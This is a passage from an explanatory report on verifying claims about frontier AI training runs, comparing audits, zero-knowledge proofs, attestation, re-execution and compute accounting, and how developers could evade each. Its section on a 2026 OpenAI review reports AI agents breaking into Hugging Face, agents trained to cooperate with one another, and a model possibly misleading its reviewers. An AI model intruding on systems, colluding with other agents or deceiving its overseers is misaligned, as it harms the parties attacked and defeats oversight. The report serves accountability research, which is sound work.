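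2. The developer gives the auditor access to the records, the model and the staff.
3. The auditor samples the records. It picks, say, 20 days of the run and compares each day's training log with the data centre's list of which jobs ran on which chips.
4. It interviews the engineers who ran the training and asks them to explain anything that doesn't add up.
5. It runs its own tests, such as searching the training data for the documents in claim B.
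6. It shows its draft to the developer, who can correct factual errors but has no say over the conclusions.
7. It writes a full report for the developer's board, and in some cases for a regulator, and a shorter one for the public. The report explains what the auditor checked, how confident it is and what it had to assume.

For claim A, the auditor mainly looks for records that contradict one another. Training on another 5 trillion tokens would have kept all 16,384 chips busy for about 17 more days. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would have used about 4,700 megawatt-hours in that time, which should show up on the electricity bill. The developer could reply that it was serving customers on those days, and the auditor would then ask for records of the customer traffic. A determined developer can fake any one of these records, but faking a dozen that have to agree is harder, especially when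 some come from suppliers.

For claim B, an auditor with the full dataset can do much better than random checks of training steps. The 15.6 trillion tokens take up roughly 60 terabytes as plain text. A program can search all of it for exact and near copies, and a person can review the matches. The search will probably find the 1,000 forbidden papers if they are in the files, but it can't find them if the developer removed them from the copy it handed over.

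### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor with access through an interface sends prompts to the model and reads the answers, as a customer would. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this "black-box" access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the specific system, works regardless of the model's internal structure, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But it provides little evidence about training. An auditor with only an interface would struggle to distinguish the models Clean and Tainted, which had the same score although only one had learned from the forbidden papers.

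*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model and observing its outputs. With the weights, an auditor can also study the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model to find out what it could do without its safeguards. This gives better evidence for outcome claims. It helps less with process claims, because finished weights don't record how the developer made them.

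That history is in the internal records: training logs, checkpoints, code, data, and accounts of how many chips each team used. These records bear directly on all three claims if they are genuine and complete.

Staff can explain the records and point to ones the auditor didn't know about. An engineer might mention a second run missing from the log, or say that nobody follows the written procedure. But employees may misremember or want to protect their employer, so the auditor should treat what they say as a lead and look for documents that confirm it.

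Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons beyond training not to rely on testing the finished model. It argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally, and that others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests AI models for developers, was preparing to work inside such companies when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Still, the point about timing seems right, because a test shortly before release can't prevent something that happened months earlier.

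### Judging whether a data filter was sensible

Suppose the developer says it kept dangerous biology out of the training data by using a small model to score every document from 0 to 1 and removing everything above 0.9. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the developer applied this rule to every committed document, but not that 0.9 was a sensible limit.

An auditor can read a random sample of the documents that passed the filter. If 40 of 400 sampled documents with scores between 0.7 and 0.9 contain usable laboratory instructions, about 10% of the documents in that range are dangerous and the limit is too high. The auditor can also ask who chose the limit. Perhaps the safety team proposed 0.7, and managers overruled it because the stricter filter would have removed too many harmless chemistry textbooks. Judging whether that was a good reason requires someone who knows the subject.

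Counting compute also involves judgement, since the European total excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards. An auditor reading the project notes might discover that one "failed" run supplied the starting weights for the main one. A proof of the main run would be valid but would omit the earlier run's compute.

Competent auditors may disagree about such questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to record their evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor or an oversight body to repeat the work. Readers of the public report can't repeat it because they lack the necessary access.

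### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can report "we found no problems" after three weeks of work or after three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to distinguish such audits. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see of the training | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements about it | Undisclosed runs, any deliberate concealment |
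| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, compute records, parts of the data | Undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All data, weights and detailed logs, with cryptographic evidence of where they came from | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus attested hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new tricks, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

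They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

At level 2, an auditor can support claim C by comparing statistical signatures of the audited and the deployed model. Claim B is harder to check because the auditor sees only part of the data and could easily miss 1,000 papers. Claim A is harder still because tracking all of a company's computing is technically difficult. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to have to take compute figures on trust. An auditor would write that there were "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold" only at level 3.

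The two upper levels also depend on technical methods, so audits at those levels can't replace them. Level 3 calls for logs backed by something like a proof of training, and level 4 for hardware attestation that can withstand a well-resourced cheat. According to the paper, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments begin soon. I find these dates hard to believe, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect even a proof of concept for their sampled proofs to take years.

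### How trust moves to the auditor

In a confidential manual audit, the auditor sees the data, code or weights that the contract covers. The regulator normally receives the auditor's conclusions and perhaps a redacted report, and the public receives a summary, so neither can repeat the check. The developer has to trust the auditor not to leak anything, and the regulator has to trust that the auditor was competent, independent and fully informed.

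Leaks of weights are relatively easy to prevent. The auditor can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, using a monitored computer that can't copy the 810 gigabytes of weights elsewhere. A training recipe is harder to contain, because an auditor can remember it and may later audit a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that sees confidential material but takes no part in decisions where it could misuse what it learned. The developer can also divide the material among several auditors, but then nobody may see enough of it to notice a contradiction. Non-disclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions help deter leaks, and auditors working under a treaty might need security clearances.

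Complete records are the hardest condition to secure because the developer keeps them. The auditor can choose its samples at random and compare documents from different departments. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor can count the refusal against the developer in its report, as financial auditors do. If the law protects whistleblowers, employees can also report missing records.

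It is hard to find auditors who are both competent and independent, because many people who understand frontier training hold shares in a frontier company. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the client and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under an independent lead.

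Auditors in other industries typically treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their income. A firm whose only work was auditing five frontier developers for equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, the auditor may hope for next year's contract. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Rotating audit teams regularly would prevent them from getting too comfortable with a client, although each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

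Somebody also has to check the auditors. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the terms of their review along with the findings.

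The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It invited the team back once so that OpenAI could answer questions about how it had compiled the data, and again to supply a more complete set after the team pointed out gaps. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, as much as an entire level 1 audit might cost.

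OpenAI decided which dates the review covered and could redact any non-public information. It agreed at the outset that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms. The reviewers state at the top of the report that OpenAI made no further redactions important to their conclusions, except where noted. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The reviewers had to paraphrase others.

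The main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. To test whether they were complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one, much as a financial auditor picks invoices and looks for them in the ledger. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The method can't reveal activity missing from both sets of records.

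Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The reviewers therefore left much of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them.

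They are also unusually frank about their independence, which the need for access to a client can limit even when an auditor is unpaid. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

The review hardly touched on training. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model involved. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain much of what happened, but it was outside the review's scope. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

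### Audit rules in Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois has the first American law that requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits start in 2028. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

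The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm MS Law Group wrote that the auditor must also assess whether internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The public gets a summary and regulators get a redacted version, so only the auditor and the developer see the full findings. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page mentions requirements for access and for keeping the results.

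Auditors can therefore probably get training records only where the framework includes a promise about training. For example, an auditor has much more reason to ask for a filter's logs if the developer has promised to filter out dangerous biology. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the bill as a sign that they don't expect it to be onerous.

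California regulates the auditors instead. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. He also signed SB 813, on how outside organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law. Under AB 1405, a state agency can investigate registered auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. Audit firms may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 draft that also prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure. These are useful remedies for biased or careless auditors, but the registry doesn't by itself require a developer to hire an auditor or provide access to its training records.

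The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access directly from providers, so it can obtain training records on request. The developer then has to trust the Commission and whoever works for it not to leak the secrets it receives.

### The September pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further than any of these laws by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the pledges as promising employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Taken literally, that includes the training records.

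Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. The company says it can't share some information with the public, such as information about compute and training, and gives evaluators deep access instead. It also works with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation while the two companies run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

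OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company. Their tasks differ:

- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints and records of the training episodes, and sets its own priorities within that run.
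- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the claims they assess is that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. They see relevant training data and records of interventions during training.
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for six weeks, according to its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor.

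Apollo can get access to some training records, but OpenAI keeps considerable control over them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the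 principles OpenAI set out in September also ask assessors to leave time for fixing problems before they publish. That is sensible for security holes, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over when bad news appears.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. I agree, since an employee studying the same questions wouldn't normally face these restrictions.

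As OpenAI describes them, none of the four assignments is to check how much compute a run used or whether particular documents were in the data. An assessor who came across the relevant records might be able to answer both questions, but could include an answer in the report only if it fell within the agreed scope.

The pledges are voluntary. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes a law that would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developers' tests and risk reports. The law would apply only to large companies' models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so someone would first have to check the compute figure.

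## Trust assumptions and costs compared on one example

Suppose the developer of the 405-billion-weight model makes claims A, B and C to a verifier, and every check succeeds. The verifier may then draw very different conclusions depending on the approach. The sentences in italics state the strongest conclusion each approach would support.

### Claim A: the run used less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP

The two sides first have to agree on which operations count, because Claim A could be true under one definition and false under another. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it covers only the operations that training requires. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips often repeat calculations to save memory. If the chips in the example repeated the whole forward pass once, the 6 would become an 8,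 and the total would rise to 5.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

A zero-knowledge proof of training establishes the claim under the narrower definition: *The committed weights result from running this algorithm on the committed data, which requires 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.* It doesn't reveal repeated calculations, because they don't change the weights. Nobody can produce such a proof today for a model of this size. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that step-by-step proofs for VGG-11, the image classifier with 10 million weights, would take 118,671 hours (13.5 years) for 150 passes over its training data, which is consistent with Kaizen's 15 minutes per iteration.

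Sampled re-execution lets a verifier say, *"The record describes a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and if 1% of its segments were false, our 300 checks would have had a 95% chance of finding one."* This addresses claim A fairly well, since 5 trillion undeclared tokens would be hard to fit into a few segments. A verifier could do it today if the developer had made the run repeatable, kept enough checkpoints, and let the verifier use the real data and weights. But published tests only cover models with up to about a billion weights, and the version that keeps the data and weights on the developer's machines exists only as a design.

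With attestation, the verifier could state that certified chips loaded the approved training program, and that the program reported processing 15.6 trillion tokens with a model of 405 billion weights. The chips might also help count repeated calculations. Ansari notes that the H100 already has FLOP counters, although Nvidia designed them for debugging and someone who controls the firmware can access them. Engineers have trained models in confidential mode on one eight-GPU server, but the example run needs 2,048 such servers.

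Federated learning establishes only which versions of the model the participants received in which rounds, which is not evidence for or against claim A at any size.

A manual audit, which is available now, can support the statement *The records we sampled agree with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and we found no sign of further training.* Scher and Thiergart describe a way to strengthen this, which they call compute accounting. The auditor adds up the chip time whose use it has verified and works out whether the remaining time would be enough for a violation. At 50% utilisation, the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP between the declared figure and the limit would take about 6.8 million chip-hours. The 16,384 chips provide 144 million chip-hours a year, so the auditor would have to account for more than 95% of those hours to rule out a violation.

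### Claim B: an exact copy, a paraphrase and another model's output

Suppose one of the 1,000 forbidden papers is in the training data word for word. An auditor with all 60 terabytes can search for it today and, if the search finds nothing, write: *We found no exact or near copy in the files that the developer gave us.*

An attested search would support the claim *The approved program found no match in the dataset with this hash.* At PAL\*M's 2.4 milliseconds per record, hashing 15.6 billion documents would take 433 days of processing, or just over four days on 100 machines, so the developer could run the search now. But to conclude anything about the model, the verifier also needs a training report with the same dataset hash, and nobody has produced one for a training run of this size.

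A zero-knowledge proof has the same gap. It would have to prove the statement *The committed weights result from the committed dataset, which contains no listed document*, but proving the part about the weights is infeasible. Faster proofs leave that part out. Tan and colleagues need only 88.87 minutes for VGG-11 because they prove how stable the finished model's loss on the committed data is under small changes to the weights. This may reveal a badly trained model, but the developer could still commit to a clean dataset that it never used. Tan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the dataset is authentic.

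The other two approaches, audits and federated learning, provide little evidence even about exact copies. An audit that makes 300 checks in a run of a million steps would probably find no listed document even if all 1,000 papers were in the data. Federated learning relies on participants to report truthfully whether their own files contain a match.

Paraphrases are harder to check for because someone has to decide what counts as one. Suppose a classifier compares every document with the list and wrongly flags one innocent document in a million, or 15,600 in total. At two minutes each, one person would need 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, to read them. An auditor can read them all and then write, *We read every flagged document and judged that none was a rewritten version of a listed paper.* A proof or an attested program can support only the claim, *No document scored above 0.9 on this measure.*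 Even that claim would be false for an honest developer, because the 15,600 innocent documents would score above 0.9. The parties would have to raise the threshold, which would let more real paraphrases through.

Proofs that a developer applied a stated filter could become practical long before proofs of the training, because they need much less computation. Running a classifier with a billion weights over the whole dataset takes about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the training compute. If proving that run took 72 to 94 times as much computation as the run itself, as FlashProve does for a model's answers, the proof would need 6% to 8% as much computation as the training. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day check complicated properties and reveal only the result. Such a system could read the 15,600 flagged documents inside an enclave.

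Now suppose the developer pays another company to generate 100 billion tokens of biology exercises, about 0.6% of the training data, using a model that was trained on the forbidden papers. None of the papers is in the developer's dataset, so claim B is true as worded, and a perfect proof would confirm it. The biosecurity agency would still have good reason to object, because the exercises could contain information from the papers.

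To exclude this case, the claim would also have to cover the other model's training data. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe how a verifier can chain attestation reports, for example from a model's fine-tuning to its answers. Here the chain would run from the other model's training data to its exercises, and then to the developer's dataset. This works only if the other company also trained its model under attestation. Otherwise, the evidence can show only that Model X wrote the text, not what Model X learned from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that trusted computing can likewise show which website a program got its data from, but not whether the site is right.

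Re-execution doesn't help, because it repeats the training on the exercises but doesn't repeat the writing of them. An auditor could at least find the invoice, read a sample of the exercises and ask the other company what its model was trained on.

### Claim C: the served model is the one this run produced

The verifier needs evidence that the training run produced a particular file of weights, and further evidence that the answers users receive come from that file.

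Attestation comes closest to providing both. It would show that the program that wrote the answer loaded weights with hash *h*, and that the training report ends with the same hash. The part about the answer should be possible today, since eight B200 GPUs have enough memory for 810 gigabytes of weights and confidential mode slows well-tuned serving by only 1% to 3%. The training report is again what is missing.

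A zero-knowledge proof can show a user that the committed weights produced the reply. FlashProve has done this for a model with 400.7 billion weights, but it handles only mixtures of experts, and the example model is dense. A dense model of this size uses about 25 times as many weights per token as that mixture of experts. If the work grew in proportion, FlashProve's speed would drop from 110 tokens per second to about four.

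A proof about a test doesn't show that users get the tested model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "deployment integrity" gap and suggests closing it with attestation of the running service, a signed log of the files each server loads, or a chain of hashes over all prompts and answers.

Sampled re-execution can supply evidence about the training, namely that the record leads from the initial weights to hash h and that the checker found no false segment in the sample. Repetition can also help check the model's answers. Xia and colleagues mention a method in which several providers run the same model and a referee settles any disagreement. It works if at least one provider is honest, but the developer would have to give the other providers its weights, which it wants to avoid.

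In federated learning, participants who kept the last version they received can compare hashes to check that the served file is the model from the final round, but only if the coordinator shows them the served file. An auditor can inspect the servers in person and report that, on the days of the visit, the inspected servers had loaded the file with hash h. This is possible today, though the developer could change the file after the auditor leaves.

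### What each approach depends on

| Approach | Who must be honest | What must remain unbroken | Who sees the secrets | What it establishes | Measured overhead | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Reviewers of the equations and the checking program | Commitments and proof system | Only the developer, but the verifier usually learns the architecture | Committed weights follow from committed data, or produced a given answer | About 1,000 times the computation for a LoRA step; 72 to 94 times for answers | All training steps: about 10 million weights. Single LoRA steps: 13 billion. Answers: 400.7 billion |
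| Sampled re-execution | Whoever repeats the steps | Commitments, unpredictable sampling, repeatable arithmetic | Whoever repeats the steps, unless the developer proves them | Large departures from the record are unlikely | 1.3% for statistical tests; 1.6% to 8.2% for repeatable training | Repeated training: 124 million weights. Repeatability measurements: 7 billion |
| Attestation | Chip maker, code reviewers, whoever guards the machines | Signing keys, chips, firmware | The developer; reviewers see the code | An approved program reported these inputs and outputs | 11% to 24% for training on one server; 1% to 3% for well-tuned serving | Attested training from scratch: 124 million weights. Confidential training: about 43 billion |
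| Federated learning | Every participant, and the coordinator | Secure aggregation, limits on collusion | Participants keep their data but see the weights | Which model versions the participants received | With proofs: 80 to 640 seconds per participant for two to four images | With proofs: digit recognition with five participants |
| Manual audit | Auditors, and whoever supplies the records | Independence, confidentiality, access | Auditors | An expert opinion on the records examined | Not measured; estimates run from $300,000 to several million dollars a year | About 1,300 transcripts in six days at OpenAI |

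The overheads cover different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the approaches. For example, the 11% to 24% overhead for attestation covers confidential training but not the hashing or the code review.

### A careless company

A careless company has nothing to hide but keeps poor records. A contractor might add a folder of web pages that includes some of the listed papers, or an engineer might forget to count a part of the run that crashed and was restarted. The first assumption to fail is that the declared files and figures match what the machines used.

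Attestation catches the extra folder almost automatically, because the program hashes the records it reads. An auditor has a good chance of finding it too, since the staff have no reason to lie. In a federated project, any participant could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

Proofs and re-execution would also expose the mismatch, but a careless company may be unable to complete them. If it didn't turn on the settings that make training repeatable, or didn't keep the checkpoints, it fails the check even if all three claims are true, so the verifier can't treat every failed check as evidence of cheating.

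### A company that would cheat if it were cheap

Ansari expects companies that cheat to rely mainly on software. They might alter poorly protected firmware, rearrange a workload to make it look harmless, or exploit bugs in the checks.

In the example, the company has an easy way around each approach. It can leave a folder out of the files it gives an auditor, so the first assumption to fail is that the records are complete. Under attestation, it can hide the 40 megabytes of forbidden papers in its training code, and the check depends on someone having read all of that code. Under re-execution, it can put the papers into a single step, which violates the assumption that a violation affects many steps. In federated learning, it can misreport what its participants did. A complete zero-knowledge proof leaves it the fewest options, but it can still paraphrase the papers, so the assumption that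 the list captures their content fails.

Ansari's standard for this kind of prover is that cheating should cost more than complying. Suppose the company has a global turnover of 20 billion dollars and the penalty is 3% of that, the most the EU's AI Act allows for providers of general-purpose models. The fine would be 600 million dollars. If the company falsifies 0.01% of the segments, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of catching it, so the expected fine is about 18 million. With 3,000 checks, it rises to about 155 million. Whether that is enough to deter the company depends on what the papers are worth to it. A regulator can raise either the fine or the number of checks.

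### A state with its own chip engineers

According to Ansari, a state's engineers could edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam or probe its interior, so the chip's integrity is the first assumption to fail under attestation. He argues that such attacks don't scale to thousands of chips, and worries more about a back door added during design, packaging or manufacture. His argument about scale fails if one machine signs for the whole run.

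The first assumption to fail in a manual audit is that the records are independent. An electricity bill is useful evidence against a company because the company doesn't control the supplier. But a state may control the supplier, the data centre and the witnesses, and could then make all their records agree. The participants in a federated project may also answer to the same government.

Re-execution depends on a cluster that both sides trust, and two rivals may never find one. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace immature technology. For example, an inspector who reads the code running on the chips doesn't need a new kind of chip, but the state must then show its code to a rival's inspector.

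The mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the state's honesty or its chips. In this example, the first assumption to fail is that the declared run is the only one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that a data centre can support a negative claim, such as that no other run took place, only if the verifier has evidence about nearly all its significant workloads.

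### Published comparisons and later results

Other researchers' comparisons agree on the main trade-offs. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast but dependent on the vendor, and re-execution as needing little computation but giving only statistical assurance. They prefer zero-knowledge proofs because anyone can check them without trusting a chip maker. Chantasantitam and colleagues use trusted hardware and say that proofs are less efficient, scalable and versatile. These judgments are compatible, but each group emphasizes the weakness of the other's approach.

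Scaramuzza and colleagues compare methods for checking a model's answers and recommend zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence must last, sampling for continuous streams of answers, and trusted hardware where the parties accept it. Their figures for trusted hardware come from older tests on image classifiers and range from 1.05 to 2.13 times the cost of running the model normally. For a small statistical model, they measured about 594 milliseconds per proof, and an average of 1.5 milliseconds per answer when proving one answer in 1,000.

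The sampling figures are uncertain because each test used only 300 answers. For another small model, checking one answer in 1,000 appeared to cost less than checking none. Probably none of the sampled streams contained an answer that needed a proof.

Feasibility ratings are harder to compare. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of both trusted hardware and partial re-execution "medium". They expected trusted hardware to take one to four years and partial re-execution one to five. They assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow 36 months for a proof of concept, which would end in mid-2029, near the end of Scher and Thiergart's range for re-execution.

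In April 2026, Ansari rated both attestation of AI workloads and proofs of training as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. On attestation, he relied on a 2024 report to say that confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs at once. The tests on eight B200 GPUs show that this is out of date, but his rating of attestation still seems right for a training run on thousands of GPUs.

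His rating for proofs of training still fits pretraining but no longer fits fine-tuning, because working prototypes now prove single fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* doesn't change the rating for pretraining, because it proves nothing about the training steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (March 2025) found relatively few publications on proofs of training.

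Claim C involves checks on models already in use. In September 2026, Ansari found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for such checks build on commercial technology already in production, though he adds that this readiness assumes a cooperative company. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and matched his ratings exactly on five, so the individual ratings are somewhat subjective. FlashProve appeared two months after Ansari's findings.

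Baker and colleagues think confidential computing "may be highly applicable" to international agreements, but the 2025 attacks on server memory make it harder to rely on when a state owns the machines.

Ansari rates physical inspection and on-site auditing as "currently deployable". The 2026 reviews at OpenAI only partly support this, because none of their published assignments covered claims like A or B.

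## Undeclared training, false inputs and combined schemes

Even with a valid proof of the example run, a regulator would know nothing about the developer's other runs. It also wouldn't know where the committed data came from, or whether the limit in claim A prevents the harm it is meant to prevent.

The most obvious gap is that the proof covers only the declared run. The developer could prove claim A for that run, then rent a second cluster and train the same architecture on 25 trillion tokens. The second run would take about 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the limit, but the proof for the first run would still be valid.

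In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) shows why the origin of data matters with the example of a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The company could commit to the stolen records and prove that it trained on them correctly.

The compute limit itself may also fail to catch dangerous models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to undermine a model's safeguards. Such fine-tuning adds practically nothing to the compute total, so claim A would remain true of a model that had become much more dangerous. A fixed limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computation. Baker and colleagues therefore want regulators to reassess such thresholds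 periodically, and they treat the choice of rule as a separate problem that verification can't solve.

### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts. The verifier has to establish that

- the developer did the declared work as described,
- the declared work complies with the rules,
- the developer did no other large jobs on its known clusters, and
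- it has no hidden clusters.

Proofs of training, re-execution and attestation mostly deal with the first two. A developer that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 99% of the time but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, the developer will build a hidden cluster, and the scheme is only about 20% effective. It can be even less effective if the developer combines several violations that are each too small to notice.

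The framework covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. The 20-cent fine-tuning job is far below that threshold. Baker and colleagues accept this gap because monitoring small jobs would intrude on ordinary computer users.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

To rule out other large jobs on a known cluster, the verifier can use the compute accounting described earlier. The example cluster has 16,384 chips, which provide 35.4 million chip-hours in 90 days. At peak speed, that would be 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the developer declares the following uses, and the verifier confirms that they took place:

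| Use over 90 days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| The declared training run | 21.3 |
| Serving customers | 9.0 |
| Experiments and tests | 3.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.1 |
| Unexplained | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **35.4** |

At 50% utilisation, the unexplained million chip-hours could have produced 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would need about 1.2 × 10^25 more FLOP to exceed the limit in claim A, so the unexplained time isn't enough.

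The total is fairly easy to measure, for example with an electricity meter on each server and cameras to catch tampering. Working out how long the declared jobs should have taken is much harder:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

The figure of 21.3 million chip-hours for the training run is based on 50% utilisation. If the developer reached 60%, the run took only 17.8 million, and the other 3.6 million could have gone to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training. At 66%, the developer could have done the full 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and broken the limit without changing any figure in the table.

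The verifier can protect itself by assuming high utilisation, but then an honest developer may appear to have done undeclared training. If the verifier assumes 60% and the developer reached only 50%, 3.6 million chip-hours of legitimate work appear unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the developer's engineers reach the assumed figure, and perhaps pay for that help.

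The computation used to serve customers is even harder to account for. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from less than 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If the developer halved the time it needs to serve the same customers, it would gain 4.5 million chip-hours, enough for 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The same percentage error also hides more computation at a larger company. With ten such clusters running for a year at 50% utilisation, an error of 1% would hide 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold.

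The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power consumption, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. The developer could also secretly skip one repetition of the forward pass that the verifier had allowed for, which would free about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, again enough to break the limit.

A developer can also pad its declarations by declaring the same job twice or by submitting code full of pointless calculations that it never carried out. The verifier can search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect pointless calculations to be harder to detect.

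### Recognising training by its power consumption

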